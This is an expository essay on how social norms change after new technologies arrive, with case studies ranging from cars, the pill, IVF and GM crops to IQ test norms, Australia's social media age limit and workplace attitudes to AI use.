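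Ogburn's most detailed example is industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, but employers could avoid paying by showing, for instance, that a fellow worker was at fault. Ogburn had no accident figures for 1870, so he applied a later death rate of 1 in 1,000 to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs and estimated 3,500 deaths a year. He concluded that the United States had needed automatic compensation since some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had it by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

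The starting date is the weak point, because the dates of the laws are on record but 1850–1870 is Ogburn's judgement of when they became desirable. Counting from 1884, when Germany adopted such a scheme, gives a lag of 31 years instead of 45 to 65. Someone who thought workers should bear their own risks would see no lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the cultural lag hypothesis, argues that the idea lasted despite such criticism because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis altogether, partly because its supporters select their cases and assume that change is progress.

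Ogburn accepted some of this, writing that whether a custom still fits its conditions is often a matter of opinion and that customs can also change first. But if nobody can tell which custom is out of date until another has replaced it, the lag can be measured only in hindsight. It is safer to count the years between a technology's arrival and a recorded change in a norm, without assuming that the change was overdue or that the technology caused it.

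### The car and the street

In 1910 most Americans thought city streets were for everyone, including children at play. They blamed the driver if someone driving faster than a horse hurt another person. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how people came to believe instead that pedestrians should keep out of the way.

At first, people tried to adapt cars to the existing use of streets. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Car companies and dealers paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. If it had passed and other cities had copied it, an existing norm would have changed the technology. Ogburn's thesis barely accounts for this possibility.

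Punishing pedestrians didn't work well either. According to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, Kansas City began arresting people in 1912 for crossing in the wrong place. But when police tried to keep pedestrians out of the road, some women hit the officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

The car industry and its allies had more success with ridicule. They promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and in a New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. In 1924 the carmakers' association began collecting accident reports from newspapers and sending the papers its own conclusions about who was to blame. "Jaywalker" appeared in 124 articles in five large newspapers that year, compared with 119 in all the years up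 to 1922.

Los Angeles combined fines with public ridicule in January 1925. A commission dominated by the car industry had hired the researcher who drafted the city's new traffic code, which included fines for jaywalking. The city delayed enforcement while radio stations broadcast talks about the rules. Police then mostly blew whistles at offenders to make bystanders laugh at them, and made more arrests only after months of warnings. Other cities copied the code.

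Norton concludes that by 1930 most people agreed that busy streets were for vehicles except at crossings. Modern opinion polling didn't exist yet, so "most people" is a historian's judgement based on newspapers, court rulings, letters and dictionaries. Pedestrians' behaviour changed less than other people's views of who was to blame, and many pedestrians still crossed wherever they could.

The main change took about ten years. Only 15% to 20% of adults would have been replaced in that time at the rates given earlier, so many people must have changed their minds or given in. Fear helped, because drivers could force people off the road whatever they believed. The change also came before cities built fast roads. Norton argues that people had to accept streets as places for cars before engineers could rebuild them for cars, the reverse of Ogburn's usual order.

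### The pill, marriage and careers

American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Unmarried women had to wait longer. In most states people under 21 were minors, and until the late 1960s no state let doctors prescribe the pill to unmarried minors without a parent's consent. Some women got the pill by pretending to be engaged.

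The norm was for women to marry soon after college and not plan a long professional training. About half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before age 23, compared with 30% of those born in 1957. Women's share of first-year law students rose from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980.

Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, propose two ways the pill could have made it easier for women to delay marriage. First, it let women put off marriage without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy that would interrupt their training. Second, once more people waited, anyone who married late had more potential partners to choose from, so waiting had less of a downside even for women who didn't take the pill. This second effect works like the thresholds in Granovetter's model.

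Abortion law, feminism and laws against sex discrimination changed at around the same time as access to the pill. Goldin and Katz separated the pill's effect from theirs by using the fact that states gave young unmarried women access in different years. Suppose that the share of graduates marrying before 23 falls from 47% to 40% in a state that has changed its law, and from 47% to 42% in one that hasn't. The second state shows what would probably have happened anyway, so only the extra two-point fall is attributed to the law. This works if the two states would otherwise have followed the same path. Goldin and Katz thought this plausible because the first states to change included Georgia and Mississippi as well as California, and because many of the laws lowered the general age of adulthood for reasons unrelated to contraception.

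The share of graduates marrying before 23 fell by 8.7 percentage points between those born in the 1940s and those born in 1950–1954. Goldin and Katz attribute 2.1 to 3.2 points of this decline (24% to 37%) to the pill.

Later research has weakened that conclusion. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, finds that the pill contributed to the change in sexual behaviour, but that access to abortion was what let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. Myers also corrected many of the dates on which state laws changed, and Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, used those dates to test whether early access to the pill raised women's college completion. A standard analysis suggested that it did, but newer methods that allow effects to differ between states and years didn't confirm it. Deneault also found that education was already changing differently in states that were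 about to liberalise abortion, which raises doubt about comparisons based on abortion laws too, although Myers studied marriage and births rather than education.

The pill may still have influenced women's plans. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review of the research, notes that a young woman who knows she will be able to control when she has children may aim for a different life before she ever uses contraception. But Japan is a reason not to attribute too much to the pill, because marriage ages there rose from the early 1970s even though the pill wasn't legal until 1999.

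Early marriage declined soon after single women got access to the pill, but how much the pill contributed is unsettled. Marriage ages are also an indirect measure of the norm, because women might have married later even if their parents and friends still expected them to marry young.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means combining an egg and sperm outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a majority of Americans in a 1969 poll thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. In the 1970s the US government stopped funding research on IVF, and Congress considered banning it.

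Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup polled Americans within two weeks of her birth. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

Reason presents this as a rapid change from revulsion to approval. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* replies that the public approved from the start, and that people tell the story of a reversal to suggest that everyone will get used to cloning and "designer babies" too. The polls can't settle the dispute because the 1969 question was about God's will, while Gallup's 1978 question mentioned couples who couldn't have a child any other way. Some people may have thought IVF was against God's will and still not wanted to deny it to such a couple. But Gallup's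 poll shows that most Americans approved of IVF when almost no one had used it.

Australian polls tracked opinion for longer. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports how many people approved of various practices.

| Practice | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
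| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |
| Surrogacy (the later poll specified payment) | 32% (1982) | 30% (1993) |

Most Australians quickly approved of IVF when it helped people form the kind of family they already approved of. Approval of its use by single and lesbian women came later and was still below half in 2000. Some of the increases may have happened without anyone dropping an objection. Disapproval of embryo donation stayed at 30% while the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, so the simplest explanation is that undecided people came to approve.

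Approval of surrogacy seems not to have changed between 1982 and 1993, but the 1982 question didn't mention payment. In the 1993 poll, 53% approved of unpaid surrogacy. Approval rose by 21 points or fell by two, depending on which 1993 answer is used.

Policy moved more slowly than opinion. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* notes that about 40 years after Brown's birth, the US government still didn't fund this kind of research. Some moral questions also remain unsettled. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of American adults wanted to ban the destruction of embryos created through IVF, about a third opposed a ban, and four in ten had no view.

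### Mobile phones in company

Handheld mobile phones went on sale in 1983, and most American adults had one by the early 2000s. In some places people could extend an older norm to phones, such as the rule against making noise in a theatre. Around 2000, commuters on an early train from Philadelphia persuaded the railway company Amtrak to give them a carriage without phone calls, so the norm against calls there formed at about the time phones became common.

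It is unclear when, or whether, a norm settled about reading messages during dinner with friends, so this case has no single lag. Reading messages makes no noise, the phone may be useful to everyone at the table, and people can disapprove of the habit while having it themselves.

### Technologies that norms or laws held back

Norms do not always adapt to a new technology. Most of the examples in this section are technologies that spread, but human reproductive cloning has not. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), a poll of 1,031 people, 86% thought cloning was a bad idea if used to let parents have a twin of their child later, and 63% thought so if it was used to give infertile couples more embryos. Many countries have since banned reproductive cloning, and no birth of a human clone has been confirmed.

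This poll is comparable to the 1969 poll on IVF because both were taken before the technology had produced a baby. Nobody knows whether the birth of a healthy cloned baby would have changed people's minds. Besides norms, safety is an obstacle, since most cloned animal embryos die before birth. A doctor with no moral objection to cloning might still refuse to take that risk with a child.

Genetically modified (GM) food is a clearer case of public resistance because it was ready for sale. American farmers began growing GM maize and soya on a large scale in 1996, and within about ten years most American soya was GM. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, while governments argued about safety, labelling and tracing. Two decades later, European farmers were growing only one GM crop, a type of maize, and most of it was in Spain. But Europe imports large amounts of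 GM soya to feed its animals, and shops don't have to label meat from those animals as GM-fed. The resistance was therefore strongest where shoppers or neighbours could see that the technology was being used.

### Why some norms changed faster

The table compares the cases, with approximate dates.

| Technology | Available | Wide use | Norm | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1890s | 1920s | Streets are for everyone | Newspapers, courts, dictionaries | About 35 years from first sale, 10 from wide use |
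| Pill | 1960 | 1965 (married women), early 1970s (single) | Women marry soon after college | Marriage ages | About 12 years from approval, under 5 from single women's access |
| IVF | 1978 | About 2% of Australian births by 2001 | Conception should be natural | Polls | Majority approval within two weeks |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | Early 2000s | No interrupting company | Quiet carriages | About 17 years from first sale; unsettled at meals |
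| Human cloning | Sheep only, 1996 | Never | No copying of people | Poll, bans | No acceptance in 30 years |
| GM crops in Europe | 1996 | Animal feed only | Food should be natural | Approvals, crops grown | Little acceptance in 30 years |

People seem more willing to accept a technology when they can see its benefit, especially when it goes to someone they sympathise with. IVF gave babies to couples who couldn't otherwise have them, while GM maize mainly helped farmers and looked the same to shoppers. In the cloning poll, support rose from 13% to 33% when the purpose was to help infertile couples.

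Organised interests strongly influenced norms around the car because the industry had money, a clear goal and influence over newspapers. But such interests don't always succeed. Large seed companies wanted to sell GM crops in Europe but faced organised opponents. Single women, meanwhile, gained access to the pill partly through laws passed for other purposes.

Moral objections to a technology are a less reliable sign that it will be rejected than they seem. They fit the rejection of cloning, but a 1969 poll about "test-tube babies" would have suggested that IVF would be rejected too. People may judge an abstract procedure more harshly than a particular family that has used it. The Australian results suggest that acceptance depended more on whether IVF challenged ideas about who should have children.

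An existing norm can slow or speed up the response to a new technology. Pedestrians already had a right to the street, so the car industry had to campaign to remove it, whereas theatre audiences could immediately apply their old rule about noise to phones. Many people had probably never needed an opinion on IVF before 1978. That may explain why approval appeared so quickly, since forming a first opinion is easier than giving up an old one.

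Six cases are too few to show which of these four factors matters most. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The cases are also famous and mostly American, and technologies that people rejected before anyone sold them are easy to overlook. The lags aren't strictly comparable either, because one comes from newspapers, another from marriage records and another from polls.

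A few cases are enough to disprove a general rule, though, and these show that norms don't change after any fixed delay. Norms can change before a technology is widely used, as they did with IVF. They can also keep a working product out of most of a continent's fields for decades, as they have with GM crops. A prediction based on a single earlier technology can therefore give almost any delay, from two weeks with IVF to more than 30 years with GM crops.

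## How developmental norms move

The ages at which young people gain abilities have mostly changed slowly, by months or the equivalent of a few test points per decade. The ages at which society expects or allows them to do things have changed more, and Australian politicians changed one such age in under two years.

### How a test gets its norms

A raw score on a new test, such as 31 correct answers, doesn't show how well someone did compared with other people. The publisher therefore gives the test to a representative sample of the population and converts each raw score into a position within that sample. For an IQ (intelligence quotient) test, the publisher sets the average for each age group at 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

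For the WAIS-5, the latest American version of a leading adult IQ test, the publisher tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 in 2023 and early 2024. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) explain in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that the publisher filled each age band separately and matched the sample to census figures for sex, ethnicity, education and region.

Test norms go out of date when people get better at the questions. American IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for most of the past century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. At that rate, an average person today would score about 115 on 50-year-old norms, higher than 84% of the people used to set them.

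Old norms distort low scores even more. On up-to-date norms, about 2.3% of people score below 70 on an IQ test, the usual threshold for an intellectual disability (doctors also consider how well someone copes with daily life). If everyone had gained 15 points over 50 years, only about 0.1% would score below 70 on norms set 50 years earlier, and most people who needed support would seem not to qualify for it.

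In the United States, the age of an IQ test's norms can determine whether someone is executed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability. Because old norms inflate scores, professional guidelines advise subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ score for each year since the publisher collected the norms. Publishers now renew IQ tests every 10 to 15 years, whereas a children's test published in 1949 went unrevised for 25 years.

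New test norms can make a child's ability seem to have declined. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* examined the records of pupils in special education. Their IQ scores dropped substantially when schools retested them on a newer version of the test, but rose slightly when schools reused the same version. The drop therefore came from the tougher comparison group rather than a decline in the children's ability.

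The correction may now be too large. Winter and colleagues analysed two studies in which people took both the WAIS-5 and an older test, with some taking the new one first. In both, the estimated American gain was only 1.2 points a decade. For a defendant who scored 74 in 2023 on the previous adult test, which has norms from 2007–2008, the usual correction gives about 69, just below the threshold, while the lower rate gives about 72. The 1.2 figure is provisional because the studies had only 186 and 98 participants and the pandemic came between the old norms and the new ones.

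### Falling scores in Norway

In several European countries, IQ scores have started to fall. Norway has some of the best evidence because its army tests young men before they serve. Their average score rose for decades, then declined among those born after 1975.

A country's average IQ score can fall without scores changing within families, for example if low-scoring families have more children or if immigrants do worse on the test. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested this explanation by comparing brothers born between 1962 and 1991. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have children can't explain a trend between them. But both the rise in scores and the later fall appeared between brothers. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), a summary of their study, Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that something in the environment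 caused both trends, though they can't tell what.

It is also unclear which abilities the rising and falling test scores reflect. If general mental ability had improved, scores should have risen most on the questions that best reflect it. *To g or Not to g?* tested this with the scores of 1,187 American children from 1957 to 1999. Gains were larger than general ability would predict on non-verbal puzzles and smaller on verbal questions. Abilities can also move in opposite directions. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found that among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, verbal fluency rose by about 0.3 points a year between 1992 and 2016, while skill at verbal analogies fell by the same amount. That sample had only 204 people in an unusual line of work.

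Norway's decline was sharpest in arithmetic and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, cites research that attributes the fall in arithmetic to digital tools and the fall in vocabulary to old-fashioned words in the test. If so, people have really become worse at arithmetic because they no longer practise it, while the vocabulary result is mostly a fault in the test. IQ trends are therefore better evidence of which skills a generation has practised than of how clever it is. A 15-point rise doesn't mean that the average person today could match the cleverest sixth of people in the 1970s at everything.

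### Earlier puberty

The trend in puberty is easier to interpret because puberty isn't measured with a test that can go out of date. Camilla Eckert-Lind and colleagues combined 30 studies from around the world in a 2020 review and found that girls' breast development began about three months earlier per decade between 1977 and 2013, or about ten months earlier over the whole period. The plausible range was wide, from half a month to five months per decade.

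The average age at first period has fallen more slowly in recent decades. In northern Europe, it fell from about 16 or 17 in the mid-19th century to about 13 by the 1960s, probably because children ate better and had fewer infections. Among American women in a large 2024 study by Zifan Wang and colleagues, it fell from 12.5 years for those born in 1950–1969 to 11.9 for those born in 2000–2005, or less than two months per decade. Weight seems to matter more now. Higher body mass accounted for 46% of the recent trend among participants with the necessary data.

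### Milestones that moved on paper

In 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its lists of what young children can do at each age. The agency moved taking a few steps alone from the 12-month list to a new 15-month list, and removed crawling from the lists entirely. Some parents and commentators concluded that the CDC had lowered its standards because children had fallen behind during the pandemic.

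The CDC changed the cut-off for its developmental milestones. The old lists mostly gave the age by which about half of children could do something, and the new ones give an age by which at least 75% can. If, for example, half of children walk by 12 months and three-quarters by 13 and a half, the change raises the published age for walking by about six weeks, even though no child walks any later.

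The experts who proposed the change began work in 2019. They wanted a missed milestone to be a clearer warning sign. If half of all children miss a milestone, a doctor learns very little when one child misses it, and will naturally tend to wait. But with the new cut-off, a child with a mild delay may pass at an age when the old list would have prompted concern. Speech therapists objected to some of the language milestones for this reason.

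### The social clock

The sociologist Bernice Neugarten used the term "social clock" for the timetable that people share for finishing education, marrying, having children and retiring. People know whether they are early, late or on time, and relatives tend to remind them of it. In a study published in 1965, Neugarten, Joan Moore and John Lowe asked adults for their own views about age and for what "most people" would think. Respondents generally thought that other people's views were stricter than their own. This resembles the pluralistic ignorance among Saudi husbands, and it means that an expected age can persist after most people stop supporting it.

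Researchers put some of the same questions to middle-class, middle-aged Americans about 20 years apart. The table shows the share who agreed.

| Statement | Late 1950s | Late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| A man should marry at 20–25 | 80% of men, 90% of women | 42% of both |
| A woman should marry at 19–24 | 85% of men, 90% of women | 44% of men, 36% of women |

Over those 20 years, the median age at first marriage rose by less than two years for both sexes and stayed within the ranges in the table. So agreement about the right age to marry collapsed well before most people were marrying outside those ranges. Because the two surveys covered different generations, they can't show how much of the change came from cohort replacement.

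Americans married later over the following decades. Women's median age at first marriage rose from 20.1 in 1956 to 28.6 in 2024, and men's rose from 22.5 to 30.2. Part of this rise reflects unusually early marriage in the mid-20th century, since the medians in 1890 were 22.0 for women and 26.1 for men. Puberty also comes earlier now, so the time between a typical American woman's first period and first marriage has grown from about seven years to about 16.

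### Teenagers who put off adult activities

Teenagers have also delayed several smaller steps towards adulthood. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Heejung Park combined seven national surveys from 1976 to 2016, which together covered 8.4 million Americans aged 13 to 19. The table gives approximate figures for students in their last year of high school.

| Had ever | Late 1970s | Early to mid 2010s |
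|---|---|---|
| Been on a date | 86% | 63% |
| Earned money from a job | 76% | 55% |
| Drunk alcohol | 93% | 67% |

Fewer teenagers also drove, had sex or went out without their parents. Part of the recorded fall in drinking is probably due to a change in the main survey's wording, which began to specify in the 1990s that a few sips didn't count.

Twenge and Park favour an explanation based on wealth and security. Parents who expect their children to live long and spend years in education have fewer children and invest more in each, so the children can take longer to grow up. The adult activities were less common in years when incomes, life expectancy and college enrolment were higher. This is weak evidence of a cause, since anything that rose steadily for 40 years would show a similar correlation.

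Schooling doesn't seem to have left students too busy to work or go out, since time spent on homework and organised activities stayed level or fell. A longer education could still matter by postponing the age at which people need an income or a spouse, and the homework figures don't count against that explanation.

Phones, a popular explanation for the trend, came too late to have started it. The share of final-year students who had drunk alcohol fell from 93% to 67%, and it was already down to about 72% when the iPhone went on sale in 2007. Phones may still have helped to keep teenagers at home after that. Twenge and Park left the role of the internet open.

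Laws also contributed. By 1988 every state had set the drinking age at 21, and from 1996 states began to make new drivers pass through stages before getting a full licence. But no comparable law limited dating, which declined almost as much as drinking.

### Australia raises an age limit

For years most social media companies set their minimum age at 13, largely because of a 1998 American law on collecting children's data. In 2024 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced a plan to restrict children's access in his state. According to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, the national government quickly took up the idea with support from both main parties. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and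 parents face no fines, but companies that don't comply can face large ones.

Many children have kept their accounts. The country's online safety regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before and around the time the law took effect, and again about three months later. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use fell by only 4.4 points, to 81.5%, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. The law allows people to watch some content without an account. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly.

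Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so an effective law should produce a jump in social media use at 16. The researchers found no clear jump, but they had designed the study to detect a very large one, of 45 percentage points in daily use, and had only 408 participants at the end. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14–15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the law may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm.

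Enforcement has continued since these surveys. Reuters' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed about 1.5 million accounts in the law's first year. That number doesn't show how many children left the platforms, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one.

### Will the new age become a norm?

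A legal age limit becomes a social norm only if people come to expect each other to follow it. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, doubt that this will happen. They surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026 and estimated that 27% of the 14–15-year-olds were complying with the limit. On average, teenagers said that about three-quarters of their peers would have to comply before they would too.

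These answers are thresholds in Granovetter's sense. Bursztyn and colleagues combined them with teenagers' beliefs about their peers and calculated that compliance would sustain itself at only about 18%. Compliance is at 27%, which means some teenagers are staying off the platforms even though fewer of their peers are doing so than they say they need. Compliance should therefore drift down unless enforcement improves. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, which makes others less likely to copy them.

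The calculation relies on what teenagers say they would do, and they may not know. A platform that checks ages properly would also remove underage users regardless of their thresholds. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to expect the norm to spread on its own.

The regulator's survey is a more hopeful sign. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Among parents, agreement that accounts were common in their child's peer group fell from 73% to 60%, and fewer felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Parents' support for the law stayed at about 68%. As with the American ruling on same-sex marriage, beliefs about other people changed within months while private opinions did not.

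These beliefs also changed more than behaviour did, perhaps partly because use has become less visible. The share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to 33%. If families believe that others are giving up social media, some may follow and make the belief true. But if children learn that their friends are only hiding their use, the old expectation could return just as quickly.

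### How other countries followed

By October 2026, seven countries had social media restrictions for children in force, according to Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026). The table gives examples from Pew, The Straits Times' *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children’s social media access*, Segye Ilbo's *호주서 시작된 청소년 SNS 규제… 세계 각국으로 확산* and LB.ua's *Італія планує обмежити доступ підлітків до соцмереж* (2026).

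| Place | Age for an account | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 16 | In force since March 2026 |
| Brazil | 16, or younger with a parent's involvement | In force since March 2026 |
| Malaysia | 16 | In force since June 2026 |
| Türkiye | 15 | In force since November 2026 |
| Greece | 15 | Starts in January 2027 |
| Britain | 16 | Planned for spring 2027 |
| Italy | 16, or 13 with a link to a parent's account | Before parliament |
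| European Union | 13, with supervised use at 13–14 | Proposed in September 2026 |

The ages range from 13 to 16, although children in these countries don't mature three years apart. Governments are choosing a balance between protection and freedom, and courts can reject their choice. France passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck it down the next month for restricting free expression too much (Associated Press, *France’s top court blocks under-15 social media ban, citing constitutional freedoms*, 2026). President Macron wants a revised version by spring. Reddit is challenging Australia's law in the country's highest court.

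The idea spread quickly partly because many adults already agreed with it. In Pew Research Center's spring survey, 82% of Australian adults supported the restrictions, including 73% of those under 30. In the United States, which has no national ban, 56% of adults would support one for under-16s. Governments therefore didn't have to wait for a new generation of voters. The children whose behaviour has to change are mostly too young to vote, which helps explain why passing the law was easier than getting them to follow it.

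### Speed, and the part technology played

The changes are easier to compare as rates.

| What changed | Approximate speed |
|---|---|
| American IQ scores | Up 3 points a decade, more recently 1.2 |
| Start of puberty in girls | 3 months earlier per decade |
| American women's age at first marriage since 1956 | 15 months later per decade |
| American final-year students who have had a job | Down 6 points a decade |
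| Australia's minimum age for social media | From 13 to 16 in under two years |
| Australian children who think most of their peers use social media | Down 11 points in a few months |

Technology is clearly the main cause of only one of these changes, the limits on social media, which wouldn't exist without the platforms. It has at most an indirect role in earlier puberty, through cheaper food and less active lives. Calculators and phones may explain some of the decline in arithmetic in Norway, but nobody has shown what caused most of the rise or fall in IQ scores. Contraception probably made it easier to marry later, though researchers dispute how much. Longer education and higher incomes are at least as plausible an explanation for delayed adulthood.

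Even the fast change in Australia began slowly. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and 19 years passed before a national law kept Australians under 16 from having accounts. Politicians did not propose a higher age until less than two years before the law took effect.

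## How norms around AI have moved since 2022

Since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, people's use of AI has changed much more than their opinions of it, and institutions have changed what they permit in some areas but not others.

Most polls about AI measure only people's own views, so the best evidence about norms comes from experiments in which people judge someone who has used AI.

### Use rises, approval doesn't

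In 2023, 21% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. By August 2026, Gallup put the figure at 53%. Meanwhile, most Americans have wanted AI to develop more slowly. The table compares a 2023 poll from Axios' *Exclusive poll* with two 2026 polls from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

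| Date | People asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voters | 72% (want it slower) | not asked | 8% (want it faster) |
| February 2026 | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| October 2026 | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The drop from 72% to 64% doesn't show that Americans have relaxed, because the 2023 poll asked a different question and came from a think tank that favours caution about AI. The two polls from 2026 are more alike and gave nearly the same result. But a steady result is hard to interpret when AI is speeding up, since someone who thought the pace was about right in both February and October had accepted a faster pace by October.

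Other surveys suggest that opinion has become more negative. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Americans were using AI more, while a growing number thought it did more harm than good in daily life and education. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and about two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust fell and worry grew. The 54% must mostly have been using older kinds of AI, since chatbots like ChatGPT weren't yet available.

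People can use AI more without liking it more, because they can find it useful themselves and still worry about its effects on society. An employee who gives up AI won't slow it down, but may fall behind colleagues who keep using it. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* found that half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. The harms that trouble people most, however, are spread across society. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Those who saw high risks most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections.

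Attitudes vary between countries. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found more concern than excitement overall. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* lists Israel and South Korea as the only exceptions. It places the United States among the most sceptical countries, with 50% of adults more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned. In emerging economies, about three in five people trust AI and 72% of employees use it, compared with two in five and 49% in advanced economies.

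Countries that use AI more also tend to trust it more, but trust fell as use grew within the 17 countries, so use alone doesn't seem to create trust. The Melbourne researchers suggest that people in emerging economies gain more from AI relative to what they had before.

Generational replacement would slowly raise approval of AI if younger people were more accepting of it, but the evidence that they are is poor. The October poll found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those over 60. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the opposite pattern among registered voters, who were asked about the use of AI rather than its development. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as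 less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and younger participants reacted more strongly. Patients may well get used to doctors using AI, but younger people won't necessarily lead that change.

### Admitting to AI use at work

Many offices now have to decide whether people should say when AI has helped them. In the Melbourne survey, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. In spring 2026, nearly 80% of the American office workers surveyed for Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. This doesn't prove that workers have become more honest, because the second survey covered only one country and a person who is usually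 open may still have hidden AI use once.

In many workplaces, people who disclose that they used AI are judged more harshly. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, showed 961 American office workers the same email summarising a business proposal. Those told that the colleague who wrote it had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that colleague for an important project. Atlassian also says they rated the colleague ten times lazier, but such a ratio can be large simply because hardly anyone suspects laziness when AI isn't mentioned. Colleagues who said they had used AI to support the team were judged somewhat less harshly than those who said it had saved them time, but still more harshly than those who didn't mention AI.

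Workers seem to anticipate such judgements. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), they relied less on AI when a human resources manager would evaluate them. Some of them later scored other workers, and they marked down those who had relied more on AI, although they knew how it felt to be judged that way. This looks like a norm that people enforce on each other, but the evaluators earned money for predicting how well each worker would do in a second job. They may have thought that heavy AI users were less able, without thinking that they had done anything improper.

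The penalty for using AI may fade once nearly everyone uses it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's author was described as junior or senior, and whether the author was said to have used AI. Engineers rated juniors as less competent than seniors for identical work, but the AI label made no detectable difference.

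Butler and colleagues contrast this with research by Gai and others at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Measured in standard deviations, it was 0.46 among them and only 0.02 among adopters, who made up 41% of the staff. If these two figures stayed the same everywhere, the average penalty would depend only on the mix of reviewers:

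average penalty = share of adopters × 0.02 + share of non-adopters × 0.46

At the Chinese company this gives 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Gai and others measured. At Microsoft, where 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code, it gives 0.03, and Butler and colleagues estimated 0.07, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If this account is right, the stigma would disappear as adoption spreads, even if nobody argued against it.

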